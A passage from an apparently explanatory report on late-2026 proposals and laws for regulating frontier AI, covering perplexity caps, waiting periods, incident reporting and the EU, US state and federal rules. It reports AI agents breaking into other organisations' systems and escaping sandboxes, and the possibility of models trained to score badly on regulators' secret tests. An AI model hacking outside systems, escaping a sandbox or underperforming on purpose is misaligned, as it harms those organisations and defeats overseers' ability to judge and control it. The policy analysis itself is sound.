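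Ivanov estimates the size of this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight models' scores did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov is not sure of, a limit on perplexity could at best cut the speed of progress roughly in half. The real effect might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

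Comparing companies' models is also difficult, because models split text into pieces in different ways. Suppose one model treats "kettle" as a single piece and gives it a probability of 1/4, while another splits it into "ket" and "tle" and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both give the whole word a probability of 1/4, but the first has a perplexity of 4 per piece and the second a perplexity of 2. Regulators could fix this by measuring perplexity per letter. They would also have to keep the test text secret, because a company subject to a limit gains if its model looks weak, and could train the model to do badly on that text.

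People can't tell from a model's perplexity score what it can do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. A threshold of 2.5 would therefore be partly a guess about where the danger begins.

Constantin notes that the November proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. It also sets no date for an agreement. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, read OpenAI's two principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI presents the proposal as a starting point. But the proposal includes neither the agency with power to take away licences nor the inspection authority that Altman wanted in 2023.

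### Amodei's agency and waiting periods

Amodei has said much more about enforcement. In June 2026 he wanted the government to require tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The law his company, Anthropic, proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

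His September essay also called for cooperation with China on safety and for outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. On 30 November, hours before OpenAI published its own proposal, Amodei outlined a law based on five principles. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the principles in detail.

Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could then stop a release or training run that posed an unacceptable risk. The rules would therefore cover models that are still inside the company, which Hinton's drug comparison leaves out.

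Evaluators would also have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices. Michael Parekh compares them to on-site bank examiners in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). An examiner in the building might notice that staff had left the monitoring off, which an outside tester could not see from the submitted model alone.

The other two principles concern speed. Amodei wants to prevent AI systems from improving AI without human involvement, because that could lead to an intelligence explosion. One method would be to make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait.

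The faster AI builds new AI, the more a waiting period slows development. Suppose a company needs 180 days to produce each new generation of models. If all work stopped during a 90-day wait, each generation would take 270 days, or 1.5 times as long. If AI had cut the work to 30 days, the same wait would stretch it to 120 days, or four times as long. A 14-day wait would stretch it to only 44 days. In practice, a company could keep working with its older models during the wait, so the delay would be shorter. Regulators would also have to decide when a new model counts as much stronger, which again requires a measure of capability.

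In September, Amodei considered two ways to control the pace of the whole industry. The government could limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or it could block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second, because it rewards companies for making models safer. Its thresholds resemble those of Altman and Brockman, but a public agency would enforce them. Parekh calls the combined powers "something close to a license to train", which is roughly what Altman asked for in 2023.

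### Which rules address which danger

Some of these rules, such as access controls, would prevent only misuse, which is one of the two main dangers. A company can check who its customers are, refuse to help with weapons and close the accounts of criminals, as Anthropic did after the hacking campaigns of 2025. These controls would not have protected Hugging Face in 2026, because only OpenAI's own staff were using the models.

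Monitoring inside the company, waiting periods and the power to stop training mainly guard against loss of control, because they apply before anyone outside the company has access to the model. Limits on capability also reduce misuse somewhat, since a weaker model is less useful to someone who wants to cause harm. But an open-weight model below every threshold could still help somebody make a pathogen.

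AI models can be tested for the risk of misuse or of loss of control. Testers might check whether a model can help a beginner plan a biological attack, or whether it breaks out of a sandbox. A law that requires only "testing" might let a company choose tests that its model passes.

Incident reports help with both dangers. If one company reports how criminals tricked its model, or how an agent got out of a sandbox, the others can fix the same weakness. But reports come too late for the first victim, and companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

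### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). At OpenAI's recent revenue of $6.7 billion a quarter, 3% of annual turnover would be about $800 million.

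Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reports that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, which may give the companies a defence. If they are right, the Act does not apply to such tests and so has the same gap as Hinton's drug comparison.

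The United States has no comparable federal law, but three states have acted. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The version signed in 2025 counted loss of control as such an incident only if it caused death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it might not have qualified under that provision.

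New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. At its second-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million in about 12 minutes. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

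Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is close to what Hinton wants. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to Amodei's plan. It would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

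Companies have also made promises that no court can enforce. On 29 September 2026 six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of protection: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board reviews the results. The accord covers both misuse, such as help with chemical weapons, and models that hack systems in unintended ways.

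In November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call is far weaker than the inspectorate Altman proposed, which could have entered laboratories. Amodei mentions a hotline between the United States and China for reporting incidents, which the White House has taken steps to set up.

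| Request | Who asked | Main danger | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety before release | Russell | Both | Not met. The MONITOR Act would require approval |
| Independent testing | Hinton, Altman in 2023, Amodei | Both | Partly met. The EU can evaluate models, and Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
| Removal of dangerous systems from the market | Russell | Both | Partly met, in the EU |
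| A licence to build, or power to stop training | Altman in 2023, Amodei | Loss of control | Not met |
| A wait before new models help build the next | Amodei | Loss of control | Not met in law. Anthropic waits 14 days |
| International inspectorate | Altman | Both | Not met |
| Limits on capability | Altman and Brockman | Loss of control | Not met. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on growth |
| Incident reporting | Amodei | Both | Met in California, and in New York from January 2027 |

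Legislators have mostly adopted the requests that burden companies least, such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting accidents. These don't delay products, whereas licensing requirements or limits on capability could block them.

These laws came after the warnings, but not necessarily because of them. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before Hinton left Google. Legislators added its rules for general-purpose models later, when the warnings were in the news, but so was ChatGPT. Stanton quotes Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, who said that US voters had shown in the November elections that they were "unhappy about AI", but their unhappiness could come from concerns about jobs or data centres rather than from the warnings.

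### The case against binding rules

President Trump prefers to leave safety to the companies. He called the September accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). In early November he accepted the idea of guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

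The argument about China is serious. Amodei himself thinks that American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead. If they had to wait a full 90 days for each new generation of models and Chinese companies didn't wait at all, they would lose their lead after two to four generations. Stanton reports that Amodei wants to slow China down too, by blocking chip exports, denying Chinese companies remote use of American data centres and protecting American models from theft. His plan therefore depends on those controls working. The argument about China is also much stronger for misuse than for loss of control, because a country gains nothing by being first to build a machine it can't stop.

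Self-policing also has practical advantages. A company's engineers understand its models better than any official does, and they can change a safeguard in an afternoon, while Congress may need years. But Amodei points out that a single company that ignores the rules can put everyone at risk. Basu notes that on the day the companies signed the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's board committees might catch such a case, but only if someone reports it to them.

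If a regulator holds back a model for a year, the delay may also lead to deaths if the model would have helped find a treatment. These deaths are hard to count, so a cautious official may ignore them. People often make this complaint about drug approval, and it would apply to AI under Hinton's proposal.

Another objection is that an administration could use the power to stop a training run to punish a company it dislikes, and Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", but a president who appoints the head of the agency would still have influence over it. Hawking's worry about world government applies here on a smaller scale, because a rule against loss of control can itself concentrate power.

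Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs quoted by Stanton, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Parthasarathy is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate.

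Even a quick agreement would take time to have any effect. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, so if the president signed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Altman and Pachocki expect AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028.
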